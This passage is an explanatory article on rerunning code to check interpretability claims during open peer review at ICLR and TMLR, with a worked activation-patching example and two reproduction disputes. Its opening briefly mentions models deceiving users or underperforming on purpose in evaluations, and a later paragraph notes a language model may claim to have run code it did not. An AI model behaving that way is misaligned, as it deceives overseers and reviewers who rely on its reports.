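# Re-running code to check interpretability claims in open peer review

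## What does it mean to reproduce an interpretability claim in open peer review?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks work inside. Training sets the numbers in a network's many layers of arithmetic, so developers can build a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" without knowing how it does so. An interpretability claim partly explains a behaviour by naming the internal parts or representations that produce it. Some of these claims matter for safety. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that examining a model's internals could expose behaviour that tests of inputs and outputs may miss, such as deceiving users or underperforming on purpose in an evaluation. They also complain that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they list convincing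 explanations that later turned out to be false.

Authors who publish an interpretability claim often release an artifact with it, which contains the code, data, model weights and instructions needed to run the experiment again. In open peer review, the submission, reviews and discussion are all public, so people who rerun the experiment can post their results alongside the paper, and the authors can answer objections there. The yearly International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that takes submissions all year, both review papers this way on the website OpenReview.

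### Who can read, comment and decide

ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions to the 2026 conference, for which 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews. Under the rules for ICLR 2027, reviews become public on 29 October 2026, and an open discussion runs until 11 November. Anyone with an OpenReview login can join the discussion, but only authors and reviewers can comment anonymously. The reviewers and the area chair, who oversees a paper's review, then confer in private until 2 December, and authors learn the outcome on 9 December. A reader who wants to influence the decision with a failed re-run therefore has about two weeks after the reviews are released to get the code working and write up the result.

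ICLR encourages authors to submit code but does not require it, so some readers will have none to run. Authors who share code can attach a file or link to an anonymous repository, and both become public with the paper. They can also post a link that only the reviewers and area chairs can open.

Public commenters have no vote on which papers ICLR accepts. For the 2026 conference, the area chair weighed the reviews and explained a recommendation in a meta-review. Senior area chairs then held those recommendations to a common standard before the program chairs settled the list of accepted papers. Public comments can also close early. ICLR froze them on 28 November 2025 because a flaw in OpenReview had exposed the names of authors and reviewers, and someone had posted reviewers' identities under 600 papers. The organisers restored the reviews to their state before the discussion and gave every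 paper a new area chair.

TMLR reviews each submission on its own schedule. An action editor screens the submission, which then becomes public, and assigns at least three reviewers. According to TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, the reviews become public once all of them are in, and the action editor makes the decision after a discussion with the authors. TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that OpenReview users can comment under their own names during the review and can volunteer as reviewers, if the action editor agrees. Under the TMLR guide for action editors, editors may ask authors to respond to signed comments from outsiders, so a reader who reports a failed re-run has a recognised way to inform the decision.

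Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, the most important question is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims. If the evidence falls short, authors can run more experiments or claim less. The second option matters a good deal in interpretability, where a re-run can reproduce every measurement and still cast doubt on the wording of the explanation.

### Who re-runs the code

Assigned reviewers have the most influence on the decision but little time. ICLR gave its 2026 reviewers about three weeks to review roughly four papers each, on average. TMLR asks for a review within two weeks for papers of up to twelve pages. Neither venue requires reviewers to open the supplementary code, and neither runs a formal artifact check of the kind that earns papers badges at some computing conferences. ICLR reviewers may ask the authors for limited further experiments, but then the people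 whose claim is in question do the work. The ICLR chairs for 2027 describe correctness as mostly objective but acknowledge that verifying it can take a huge amount of work.

Readers who comment can pick the one paper they doubt and spend as long on it as they like, though the discussion may close before they finish. Unlike reviewers, they sign their public criticism of colleagues.

Researchers writing a later paper can spend months on experiments that no reviewer would have time to run, but they need a result worth publishing. TMLR's criteria give the example of a class report that merely re-runs a published experiment, which the journal could reject for lack of interest. A systematic study of a method's robustness could qualify. The rule is reasonable for a journal, but it probably favours re-runs that contradict or extend the original and leaves successful repeats under-reported.

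Coding agents are AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps on their own. They can work for any of the people above. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited AI help if reviewers disclose it and also submit their own original assessment. The policy covers the text of reviews and does not mention agents that run a paper's code. TMLR likewise lets reviewers use language models as assistants if they read the paper and form their own opinion. At both venues, a person is responsible for whatever an agent finds.

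### The methods in dispute

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. Most interpretability claims are based on reading or changing these numbers.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept, such as whether a sentence is true, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat probes as a source of hypotheses and to test those hypotheses by intervening on the network.

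Activation patching is an intervention in which researchers copy activations from one run of the network into another and look for a change in the output. They can search for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task, by patching many parts in turn. In language models the components are often attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. A circuit is faithful to the extent that it approximates the behaviour of the whole network.

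A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that researchers train to represent a model's activations using a few active features from a very large set. They usually name a feature by finding what the texts that activate it most have in common. But as Sharkey and colleagues point out, the same procedure often yields plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions in activation space. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence until we know how often random directions get plausible labels too.

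### What a re-run can keep and what it can change

People use "reproduce" for several different activities. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes them by whether the data and the analysis stay the same. The report covers a programme at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, where fewer than half of the reviewers who had access to code in 2019 looked at it.

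| A result is | Data | Analysis | Test in a patching paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible | Same | Same | Run the released script on the released prompts and model |
| Replicable | New | Same | Run the released script on newly written prompts |
| Robust | Same | Changed | Rewrite the code, or measure the effect in another way |
| Generalisable | New | Changed | Test the same explanation with other prompts and another method |

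The same table works for probes and SAEs with small changes. For example, retraining an SAE on the same activations with a different dictionary size tests robustness.

The scheme fits interpretability less well than it fits the usual machine-learning experiment, which trains a model and reports its score. Interpretability studies the trained model itself. Repeating the analysis on a second model arguably changes the data, but a failure there may only mean that the two models work differently, and the claim about the first could still be true. It seems best to record a change of model separately from a change of prompts.

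Pineau and colleagues also discuss the objection that released code may contain mistakes, which rerunning it would repeat. They see real value in reimplementing an algorithm from its description, which they class as a test of robustness. They add that the original code still makes a result much easier to verify.

### A worked example

Suppose a paper claims that one attention head in a language model carries a landmark's city to the end of the sentence, where the model names it. The numbers below are invented, but the procedure is the standard one that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe. It takes three runs:

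1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researchers save the head's activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researchers overwrite this one head's activations with the saved ones.

The model gives every possible next word a score, its logit. The researchers subtract the logit of "Rome" from the logit of "Paris" and obtain 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. A difference of 3 makes "Paris" about twenty times as likely as "Rome", and a difference of −1 makes "Rome" nearly three times as likely as "Paris". The share of the effect that the patch recovers is

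(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 75%.

A score of zero means the patch did nothing, and 100% means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Scores outside that range are possible, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. That paper also takes the absolute value of the denominator, because on prompts the model gets wrong, the usual formula would reward patches that make it more wrong. Such details are easy to miss without the code. The score also depends on the unit. When the same three runs are converted into the probability of "Paris" as against "Rome", the patch recovers about 90%.

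**An exact re-run** uses the same script, prompts and model, and should return 75% again. If it does, the authors reported what their code produces. If it returns 40%, the paper's evidence no longer holds, though the head might still do what the authors think. An exact re-run cannot expose an error in the code. If a numbering mistake makes the script patch the neighbouring head, it will return 75% every time, and somebody has to read or rewrite the code to find the mistake.

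**A new seed** changes a program's random choices, so what it tests depends on what those choices affect. In the example, the prompts and the model are fixed and nothing is chosen at random, so the answer stays at 75%. Many papers instead draw a few hundred prompts at random, or corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its words. In those cases, results between 72% and 78% across five seeds would show that the figure is stable, while results from 10% to 110% would show that 75% was due to chance and could not support a claim on its own. Agreement across seeds is little evidence for the explanation, because every rival account of what the head does predicts the same agreement.

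New prompts can overturn the explanation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts in the experiment, and that it picks out whatever differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in city, but also in country and language. A sceptic could save the head's activations on a landmark in Marseille and patch them in. If the model now favours "Paris", the head was carrying something like "France", and the paper's account is wrong even though its 75% was correct. If the effect vanishes for most other landmarks, the claim must be narrowed from landmarks in general to the Eiffel Tower.

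**A random baseline** can be just as damaging. The sceptic repeats the measurement on heads picked at random. The paper's 75% stands out if these heads typically recover 2%, but if they recover 70%, the paper has found nothing special about its head. The random heads should sit at a similar depth in the network, since a component in a late layer of the clean run already reflects the computation of all the earlier ones, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, and may score well for that reason alone. An untrained copy of the model, which is a natural baseline for probes and SAEs, would work poorly here because it would favour neither city after either prompt, so the formula would divide by a number close to zero. The scheme of Pineau and colleagues does not cover baselines, because a baseline estimates what the score would have been if the explanation were false rather than repeating the finding.

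A claim that passes all four checks can still be too strong. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether the head is sufficient to restore the answer. Testing whether it is necessary requires copying corrupted activations into the clean run, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. Models sometimes contain backup heads that take over when the usual one fails, and in one case they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. Patching one site at a time can also miss effects that depend on two sites together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this in idealised cases. When the connections are affine (weighted sums plus a constant), single-site patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions in a class of cubic interactions between two sites, and the undetected share rises to 71.4% with five sites.

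## How often do reviewers look at or run the code?

All of these checks require somebody to open the code, and the best figures on how many reviewers do so are now seven years old. At the end of the NeurIPS 2019 review period, the organisers surveyed reviewers about the code that came with their papers. Pineau and colleagues report how many answered yes to each question:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
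| Was code provided? | 5,298 |
| If provided, did you look at it? | 2,255 |
| If provided, was it useful in guiding your review? | 1,315 |
| If not provided, did you wish you had it? | 3,881 |

When reviewers had code, they looked at it in 43% of cases and found it useful in 25%. The 3,881 answers in the last row suggest considerable unmet demand for code, but Pineau and colleagues do not say how many reviewers lacked it, so the share of those reviewers who wanted it is unknown.

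The organisers did not ask whether reviewers had run any code. A reviewer who opened one file to find a missing setting could truthfully answer yes to the second and third questions. Almost everyone who ran code would also have said they looked at it, so at most about 43% of those who answered ran any, and the real share could be a small fraction of that. Reviewers also had some reason to exaggerate their diligence.

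Some reviewers may not have noticed the code. About 40% of authors reported supplying it with their submission, but for more than a quarter of those papers no reviewer confirmed this. Inaccurate reports from authors may explain part of the gap. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), a study of the checklists that authors fill in at language-processing conferences, notes that some may tick the box for code they only promise to release. The same study cites a survey from the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), in which 18.3% of reviewers had been able to look at code and found it useful. That is lower than the 25% at NeurIPS, but the ICML figure seems to include reviewers who received no code, so the two conferences may not have differed much.

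Code might help a paper even if nobody runs it. Pineau and colleagues found that NeurIPS submissions with code received higher scores (p < 10⁻⁸). According to *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022), reviewers often believe that code indicates reproducibility. But the association may also exist because careful authors are more likely to share code and to write good papers. In the language-processing data, papers with and without a code link had nearly the same acceptance rate.

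### What conferences ask of authors and reviewers

The organisers of ICML 2019 strongly encouraged authors to submit code and said they would take its availability into account. *FAQ on ICML 2019 Code Submission Policy*, by program chairs Chaudhuri and Salakhutdinov, explains the terms. Submission was optional. Only a paper's assigned reviewers and area chairs could see its code, and they had to delete it at the end of the review cycle. Authors could not revise the code during the feedback period, so a reviewer who found a bug could not test a corrected version.

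NeurIPS 2019 expected but did not require code for accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. Authors could submit the code as late as the deadline for the final version, and the organisers did not expect reviewers to use it to judge whether the work was sound. Many interpretability papers analyse an existing model without proposing a new algorithm, so the expectation would not have applied to them.

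Authors supplied code with 36% of ICML submissions and 40% of NeurIPS submissions that year. Those shares rose to 67% and 74.4% for the final versions, so authors supplied much of the code after the reviewers had finished.

Pineau and colleagues list the objections they heard to any code policy: some data are private, some software belongs to companies, and some experiments need more computing power than any reviewer has. They reply that authors with private data can add results on a public dataset, and that most industry authors at NeurIPS 2019 reported releasing code by the final deadline. The objection about computing power is harder to answer for the largest models, but weaker for interpretability experiments on small public ones. In *ICML 2019 encouraged code submission. That is great!*, an ICML area chair writes that if a paper's argument is largely empirical, its authors have to convince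 reviewers that the experiments took place as described, and that sharing the implementation is the best way to do that.

The rules have changed little since. NeurIPS (2026), ICML and ICLR all encourage authors to submit code and leave reviewers free to ignore it:

| Conference | Authors | Assigned reviewers | Reviews made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Encouraged to upload code, and to explain why if it is not self-contained and executable | Welcome to read it, not required | Accepted papers, and rejected ones if the authors opt in |
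| ICML 2026 | Encouraged to submit code; its availability counts in the decision | Encouraged to read it, not required | Accepted papers, and rejected ones if the authors opt in |
| ICLR 2027 | Encouraged to submit code and add a paragraph on reproducibility | Encouraged to review it, not required | All papers |

Under the ICML rule, a paper can earn credit for an archive that no reviewer opened. The main review forms at NeurIPS and ICML don't ask about code, so organisers will not learn from them how many reviewers opened the code. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce the results, and a reviewer can judge that from the text alone.

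Reviewers who want to run the code face extra work. NeurIPS warns them that nobody has vetted it for security and recommends running it in a container, in a virtual machine or on a cloud machine cut off from the network. They may not give the code to AI models, including coding agents, that the conference has not approved.

NeurIPS makes one exception, in its separate track for evaluations and datasets. If a paper's main contribution is a reusable tool, the authors must submit code with the paper, and NeurIPS instructs reviewers to verify that it is accessible and executable. This rule could cover an interpretability toolkit, but not a main-track paper about what an attention head does. Code that passes this check can still return different numbers from those in the paper. Reviewers in this track may not use AI models or agents, so they have to check the code by hand.

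Reviewers often have no code to run. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined accepted papers from five large machine-learning and computer-vision conferences between 2021 and 2025. Depending on the conference, 40% to 50% had public code, and the share fell at all five in 2025. The share at NeurIPS 2019 was much higher, at 74.4%, but that figure came from checklists the authors filled in themselves, while Hicsonmez and colleagues used a largely automated check of whether a repository contained code.

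### What the reviews themselves report

Nobody appears to have done a large-scale count of how many reviews report running a paper's code. Hicsonmez and colleagues say that reviewers currently browse the code for missing details rather than evaluate it in full, which suggests that they rarely run it.

The 48 reviews support little more than the claim that reviewers rarely report running code. The sample is too small to show that they never run it. If each review had an independent 6% chance of reporting a run, a sample of 48 would still contain none about one time in twenty. Reviews of the same paper are not really independent, because code that is easy for one reviewer to run is easy for the others. If we treat the 16 papers as the sample instead, the same calculation allows a rate of up to about 17%. If 40% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 concerned papers with code, a 6% rate would mean roughly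 1,800 reviews reporting a run.

Nobody appears to have counted how often reviewers look at or run the code for interpretability papers. They might do so more often than for other papers, because many of the experiments use small public models and finish quickly. They might also do so less often, if they think the interpretation is the weak point of such papers and spend their time on that.

Scientists in other fields do not seem to expect reviewers to open code either. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 experts assessed reviews, some written by AI systems, of papers in Nature-family journals. One expert remarked that an AI reviewer, unlike the human reviewers, had gone to the authors' repository and analysed the scripts. Another thought a human would not have opened the raw code to find a particular error. These remarks are impressions, since the experts were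 not asked to count how often reviewers open code.

People evidently do try to use released code after publication. *ReproRepo* (2026) drew on the issue pages of GitHub, where most researchers host their code and users can report problems with it. Of 12,686 papers, 1,149 (about 9%) had at least one report of a reproducibility problem. There were 7,553 reports in total, many of them about a few heavily used repositories. These counts leave out people who ran the code without trouble, people who gave up without reporting a problem, and organised reproduction challenges, whose volunteers file their reports separately. Still, the counts suggest that much of the re-running happens where an area chair would never see it.

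### What it would cost to check

The quickest useful check is to recompute a paper's reported scores from saved outputs, without running the model. Hicsonmez and colleagues want conferences to assign this check to reviewers, and they timed five experienced reviewers doing it. A short script took about 5 minutes, and a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. In the landmark example, the reviewer would receive the saved logits and recompute the 75%. The reviewer could catch an error in the formula or a miscopied number, but could not discover that the script had patched the neighbouring head.

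Finding that mistake takes longer. The reviewer has to install the software, download the model, run the main experiment and read the code that performs the patch. Suppose this takes eight hours. That is an assumption, and probably too high for a tidy notebook on a small model and too low for a paper that trains its own sparse autoencoders. ICLR reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for the 2026 conference, or about 4.2 each, and that 13,763 papers received a decision, of which 5,355 were accepted. Dividing the work evenly gives the following extra hours per reviewer:

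| Who checks | Number of checks | At 1 hour per check | At 8 hours per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reviewer, for every review | 76,139 | 4.2 | 34 |
| One reviewer per decided paper | 13,763 | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| One reviewer per accepted paper | 5,355 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

Asking every reviewer to check every paper carefully would add most of a working week to a review period of about three weeks. Most of that time would be spent on duplicate work, with several people installing the same software to run the same script. One careful check per accepted paper would take about 43,000 volunteer hours in all, or 7% of the 609,000 hours in the first scenario. The total would be lower still because some papers have no code.

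The work would not be spread as evenly as the averages suggest. A check cannot be split into two-hour pieces, so in practice about three reviewers in ten would each spend a full day on one. They would need suitable hardware and enough knowledge of the method to recognise a mistake. Checking only accepted papers also means a failed check comes too late to affect the decision, unless the organisers make acceptance conditional on the check. Pineau and colleagues note that database conferences, which have run such checks since 2008, nevertheless recommended concentrating on accepted papers, where the effort is likely to have more impact.

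### How to count re-runs from public reviews

Researchers could make the missing count from public material. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, studied about 124,000 ICLR reviews using public OpenReview records that go back to 2018. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) used the same source to study how scores changed in 2024 and 2025. These studies show that the reviews can be collected, so the remaining work is mostly reading them carefully.

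To count how often reviewers look at or run code, researchers would start with submissions whose code was available during review. They would then search the reviews and comments for phrases such as "ran the code", "the script fails" or "could not reproduce", and count assigned reviewers and public commenters separately. Reading a random sample would not be enough, because if one review in 200 reported a run, 500 randomly chosen reviews would contain only two or three on average, with an 8% chance of containing none.

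Most of the hits would be false alarms, because reviewers use "reproducible" mainly to comment on how much detail a paper gives. Two people would have to read each hit independently and decide whether the reviewer asked for code, noted that it existed, read it, ran it unchanged or altered it. They should also read a sample of the reviews the search did not flag, to estimate how many runs it missed. Interpretability papers would need a separate count, and someone would have to pick them out by hand, since a keyword such as "interpretable" also appears in papers that make no claim about a network's internal parts.

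Even a perfect reading of the text would give a biased answer. Reviewers who run the code have more reason to mention it if they get an error than if they get the expected numbers, so the count would understate how often people run code and overstate how often it fails. It would also miss anything reviewers reported in the private discussion with the area chair or in comments that only the organisers can read. Reviewers can also revise their reviews, and the public record may no longer include the earlier version. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* contains score changes for 2024 and 2025 that are no longer available through standard means. ICLR 2026 would be a particularly poor year to choose because the organisers froze the discussion early.

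A few reports of running the code might also be false. ICLR flagged reviews in 2026 that two detectors classified as entirely AI-generated, and a language model can write that it ran the code when it didn't. A count should give more weight to reports that include an error message, a number or a link to the output.

The text search would be even weaker at NeurIPS and ICML, since reviews of most rejected papers stay private. It would be simpler for the organisers to ask every reviewer on the review form whether they ran the code, only read it, or didn't open it. This would also record successful runs that reviewers don't mention in their reviews.

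## What happens when a finding depends on one choice in the experiment?

In two well-documented disputes, researchers repeated an experiment and got the published result, but the result disappeared when they changed one design choice. In both cases, the researchers were writing their own papers. In the earlier dispute, the original authors replied in the public discussion on OpenReview. Counting re-runs would not show what people learn from them.

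### The information bottleneck theory

In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed an account of how deep networks learn, based on a quantity called mutual information. The mutual information between a network's input X and the activations T of one layer is the amount by which knowing T reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

The entropy H(X) measures the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X|T) is the uncertainty left once T is known. In the main experiment, the input was one of 4,096 equally likely patterns, so H(X) was 12 bits. A layer that responds differently to every pattern carries all 12 bits, while one that only sorts the patterns into two equal groups carries 1 bit.

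Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network, whose layers narrowed from 12 units to 2, to sort these patterns into two classes. They tracked how much information each layer carried about the input and about the correct class. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, break the resulting theory into three claims:

- Training has a fitting phase, in which a layer gains information about the input and the class, followed by a compression phase, in which it loses information about the input.
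- Compression is why deep networks generalise, meaning that they do well on examples outside their training data.
- Compression comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which computes each update from a small random sample of the data.

The theory attracted a lot of interest. In *Opening the black box of deep neural networks via information* (2017), a post on his research blog that shares the paper's title, Adrian Colyer wrote that the paper "fully justifies all of the excitement surrounding it". Nine days later, in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2017), he covered the critique by Saxe and colleagues, then an anonymous ICLR submission, and called it an important update on the theory's limitations. Because ICLR makes submissions public, his readers learned of the problem before the conference had accepted the critique.

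The weak point was the measurement. Activations are continuous numbers, and two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same ones. Measured at full precision, a layer would therefore usually carry all 12 bits throughout training, and no phases would appear. To avoid this, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby grouped the activations into bins. Their hidden units used the tanh function, which maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. They divided that range into 30 equal bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical.

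The number of bins limits how much information a layer can appear to carry. A layer of two units with 30 bins each has 900 distinguishable states, so the limit is 9.8 bits. With ten bins each, the limit would be 6.6 bits, even though the network would be the same.

### Replacing tanh with ReLU

Saxe and colleagues ran the code that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had supplied and saw the same two phases. They then replaced tanh in the hidden layers with ReLU, a more commonly used function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The compression phase vanished, and every ReLU layer kept gaining information about the input.

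Swapping tanh for ReLU changed the measurement as well as the network. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so Saxe and colleagues could not keep the original bins. They used 100 bins between the lowest and highest activations that occurred during training. To check that the new bins weren't responsible for the different result, they trained larger networks on images of handwritten digits and estimated the information by a method that does not use bins. Again, the tanh network compressed and the ReLU network did not.

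They explained the difference with a toy network that has a single hidden unit. The unit multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight and applies tanh, and the researchers put the result into one of 30 bins. The input fully determines the bin, so the information is simply the entropy of the bins, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of landing in bin i. That formula gives:

| Weight | Information about the input | Where the activations fall |
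|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 bits | 82% in the four bins nearest zero |
| 1 | 4.9 bits | Spread widely, with no bin above 5% |
| 10 | 2.0 bits | 87% in the two end bins |
| 100 | 1.2 bits | 99% in the two end bins |

Weights tend to grow during training. As they do, the measured information rises and then falls towards 1 bit, because the unit saturates and nearly every input pushes it close to −1 or 1. This looks like a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, but the bins exist only in the measurement. Activations of 0.95 and 0.99 share a bin, yet the next layer still receives two different numbers. A ReLU unit sends half of the inputs to zero and spreads the other half more widely as the weight grows, so with bins of fixed width the measured information keeps rising.

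The claim about generalisation fared no better. Saxe and colleagues found networks of all four kinds:

| | Generalises well | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses | tanh network on the original task | tanh network trained on 30% of the data |
| Does not compress | ReLU network on the original task | Linear network with as many training examples as inputs |

A linear network applies no function such as tanh or ReLU between its layers, so Saxe and colleagues could calculate the information exactly after assuming a fixed amount of added noise. These networks are small, and compression might still help in larger ones. But the results in the table rule out the general claims that networks need compression to generalise and that compression guarantees generalisation.

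To test the claim about randomness, they computed every update from the whole dataset, which removes the random sampling, and the tanh networks still compressed. They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random updates create uncertainty about which weights a training run will end with. More of that uncertainty does not imply more compression, which concerns uncertainty about the input once a particular network's activations are known.

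Saxe and colleagues did support part of the original intuition. When they gave a linear network 30 useful inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, its information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell. But the fall happened while the network was still fitting the useful inputs, and its total information about the input showed no compression phase.

### The argument on OpenReview and afterwards

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby defended their work on OpenReview while the critique was under review, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) recount in *Information Bottleneck*. In a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", they accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information correctly and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded with further experiments using two other estimators and still did not see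 the phases. ICLR accepted the critique, *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, and lists it as a poster.

The public discussion led to more evidence before the decision, as open review is supposed to. But it could not end the dispute, because each side had a network and an estimator that supported its view.

The complaint about estimation pointed to a real difficulty, though one that arguably hurt the original theory more than the critique. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues made this difficulty central to the 2019 journal version of their paper, *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. The true mutual information in a deterministic network with continuous values is typically infinite, so a better estimator has no finite value to approach, and any finite estimate reflects the bins or noise that the researchers assumed. They also worded their own claim more carefully,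 saying that ReLU networks do not show a compression phase "under standard training procedures".

Other researchers kept trying new estimators. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, at ICLR 2019, used bins that adapt to the activations and reported compression, though Lorenzen and colleagues class the results as mixed. Noshad and colleagues applied a different estimator to a ReLU network and saw both phases. Among 21 empirical studies, including the original and the critique, Lorenzen and colleagues count six in which compression was observed, six in which it was not, and nine with mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv himself co-authored one of the six in which it was not observed, a study of infinitely wide networks.

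Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks that round every activation to one of 256 values as they run, a technique called quantisation. Because the rounding is part of the network, its activations have a finite number of states, so the researchers could compute the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. They repeated the original task 50 times with each activation function.

Each side was partly right. With tanh, the output layer and the last hidden layer compressed, so the original observation was not just an artifact of binning after the fact. With ReLU, the output layer compressed but the hidden layers did not, as Saxe and colleagues had said. Saturation is probably still the cause in the tanh network, because a saturated unit maps many inputs to the same rounded value. This network actually loses the information, whereas in the original experiment the information was lost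 only in the measurement.

The activation function alone doesn't determine whether compression appears. Lorenzen and colleagues also trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units, and it did show small compression phases. Its accuracy was only about 90%. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95%, but they lost so little information that the exact measurement stayed near its maximum. This is a serious problem for the theory as an account of why deep learning works, because the more accurate networks hardly compressed at all. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the method is a limited tool for analysing deep learning, and they acknowledge that they did not resolve the controversy about compression as they had hoped.

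### Grid cells in networks that track position

The second dispute is about networks that neuroscientists use as models of the brain. Mammals have grid cells, neurons that fire when the animal is at places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. Researchers have long suspected that these cells help with path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its movements.

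Starting in 2018, several groups trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, to perform path integration in simulation, and reported that units resembling grid cells emerged. Banino and colleagues wrote in *Nature* in 2018 that this happened in "a generic network trained to path integrate". If so, the task would explain the representation, and perhaps why evolution produced it.

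*A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) offered a mathematical explanation of why the hexagons appear. The expanded version in *Neuron*, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), reported that even the best units of Banino and colleagues looked unlike real grid cells, and that as a group the units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Sorscher and colleagues obtained much clearer hexagons by replacing tanh with ReLU, the same change that had removed compression in the other dispute.

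In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (NeurIPS 2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete then trained more than 11,000 networks to test how much the result depended on such choices. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to output its location. The researchers varied the architecture, the activation function, the training method, the random seed and, most importantly, the target, meaning the form in which the network had to output its location.

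The simplest target is a pair of coordinates. Another is a pattern of activity across many output units, each most active at its own spot in the arena, loosely like the brain's place cells. Each unit's activity can fade smoothly with distance from its spot, following a Gaussian curve, or it can have a centre-surround shape, high at the spot and below zero in a ring around it. Sorscher and colleagues had used a centre-surround target.

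Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as successful at the task if its average error was below 10 centimetres. A network passed their lenient test for grid cells if just one unit's activity map scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry. Most networks learned to track position, but few passed the grid-cell test. Grid cells did not emerge with coordinates or Gaussian targets, but they did with the particular centre-surround target from the earlier papers, so Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the main published result. They had also concentrated their search around settings known to produce grid cells, which should have favoured the original claim.

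### Why the target matters so much

Sorscher and colleagues' own theory explains most of this. To reproduce the target efficiently, the hidden units' activity should match the wave patterns that are strongest in the target. For a Gaussian bump of width σ, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency k is proportional to exp(−σ²k²/2). This is greatest at k = 0, which corresponds to uniform activity across the arena. Subtracting a wider bump weakens the low frequencies. If the two bumps are well balanced, the strongest patterns are waves of a single wavelength running in every direction. Requiring activity to be non-negative, as ReLU does, then favours combinations of three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal pattern.

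Schaeffer and colleagues found that earlier papers had described the training target incorrectly, as a difference of two Gaussian curves of equal height. With equal heights, the wider curve outweighs the narrower one, which favors uniform activity. The code instead subtracted one softmax from another. A softmax rescales a set of numbers so that they add up to one, so the difference adds up to zero and uniform activity loses its advantage. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as the papers described it, no grid cells appeared. Someone reimplementing the experiment from the text alone would have failed to reproduce the result and might not have known why.

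They also tried Gaussian curves of unequal height. The theory predicts grid cells within a narrow range of settings, but only one of the 1,086 runs inside that range matched the softmax version. Two other runs with the same settings but different random seeds did poorly. Most of these networks scored no better than smoothed noise, the same random baseline that Sorscher and colleagues had used against Banino and colleagues.

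Even with the favoured target, the networks lacked important properties of the brain's system. Real grid cells come in groups with different spacings, each about 1.4 times the next smallest. The networks produced a single group, and its spacing depended on the width the researchers chose for the target. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the target more like real place cells, which respond to areas of different sizes and often to several places, the networks still tracked position accurately but no longer developed grid cells.

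Nayebi and colleagues reported in 2021 that such networks predict recordings from a mouse's grid-cell region almost as well as recordings from other mice do. Schaeffer and colleagues could not examine the analysis because the code was not public. They conjectured that the networks predicted well simply because they gave the regression a richer set of patterns to fit. Sorscher and colleagues (2023) provide some support for this. They found that randomly generated patterns with the same basic statistics as the recordings predicted them about as well as recordings from another animal did.

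### The original authors' reply

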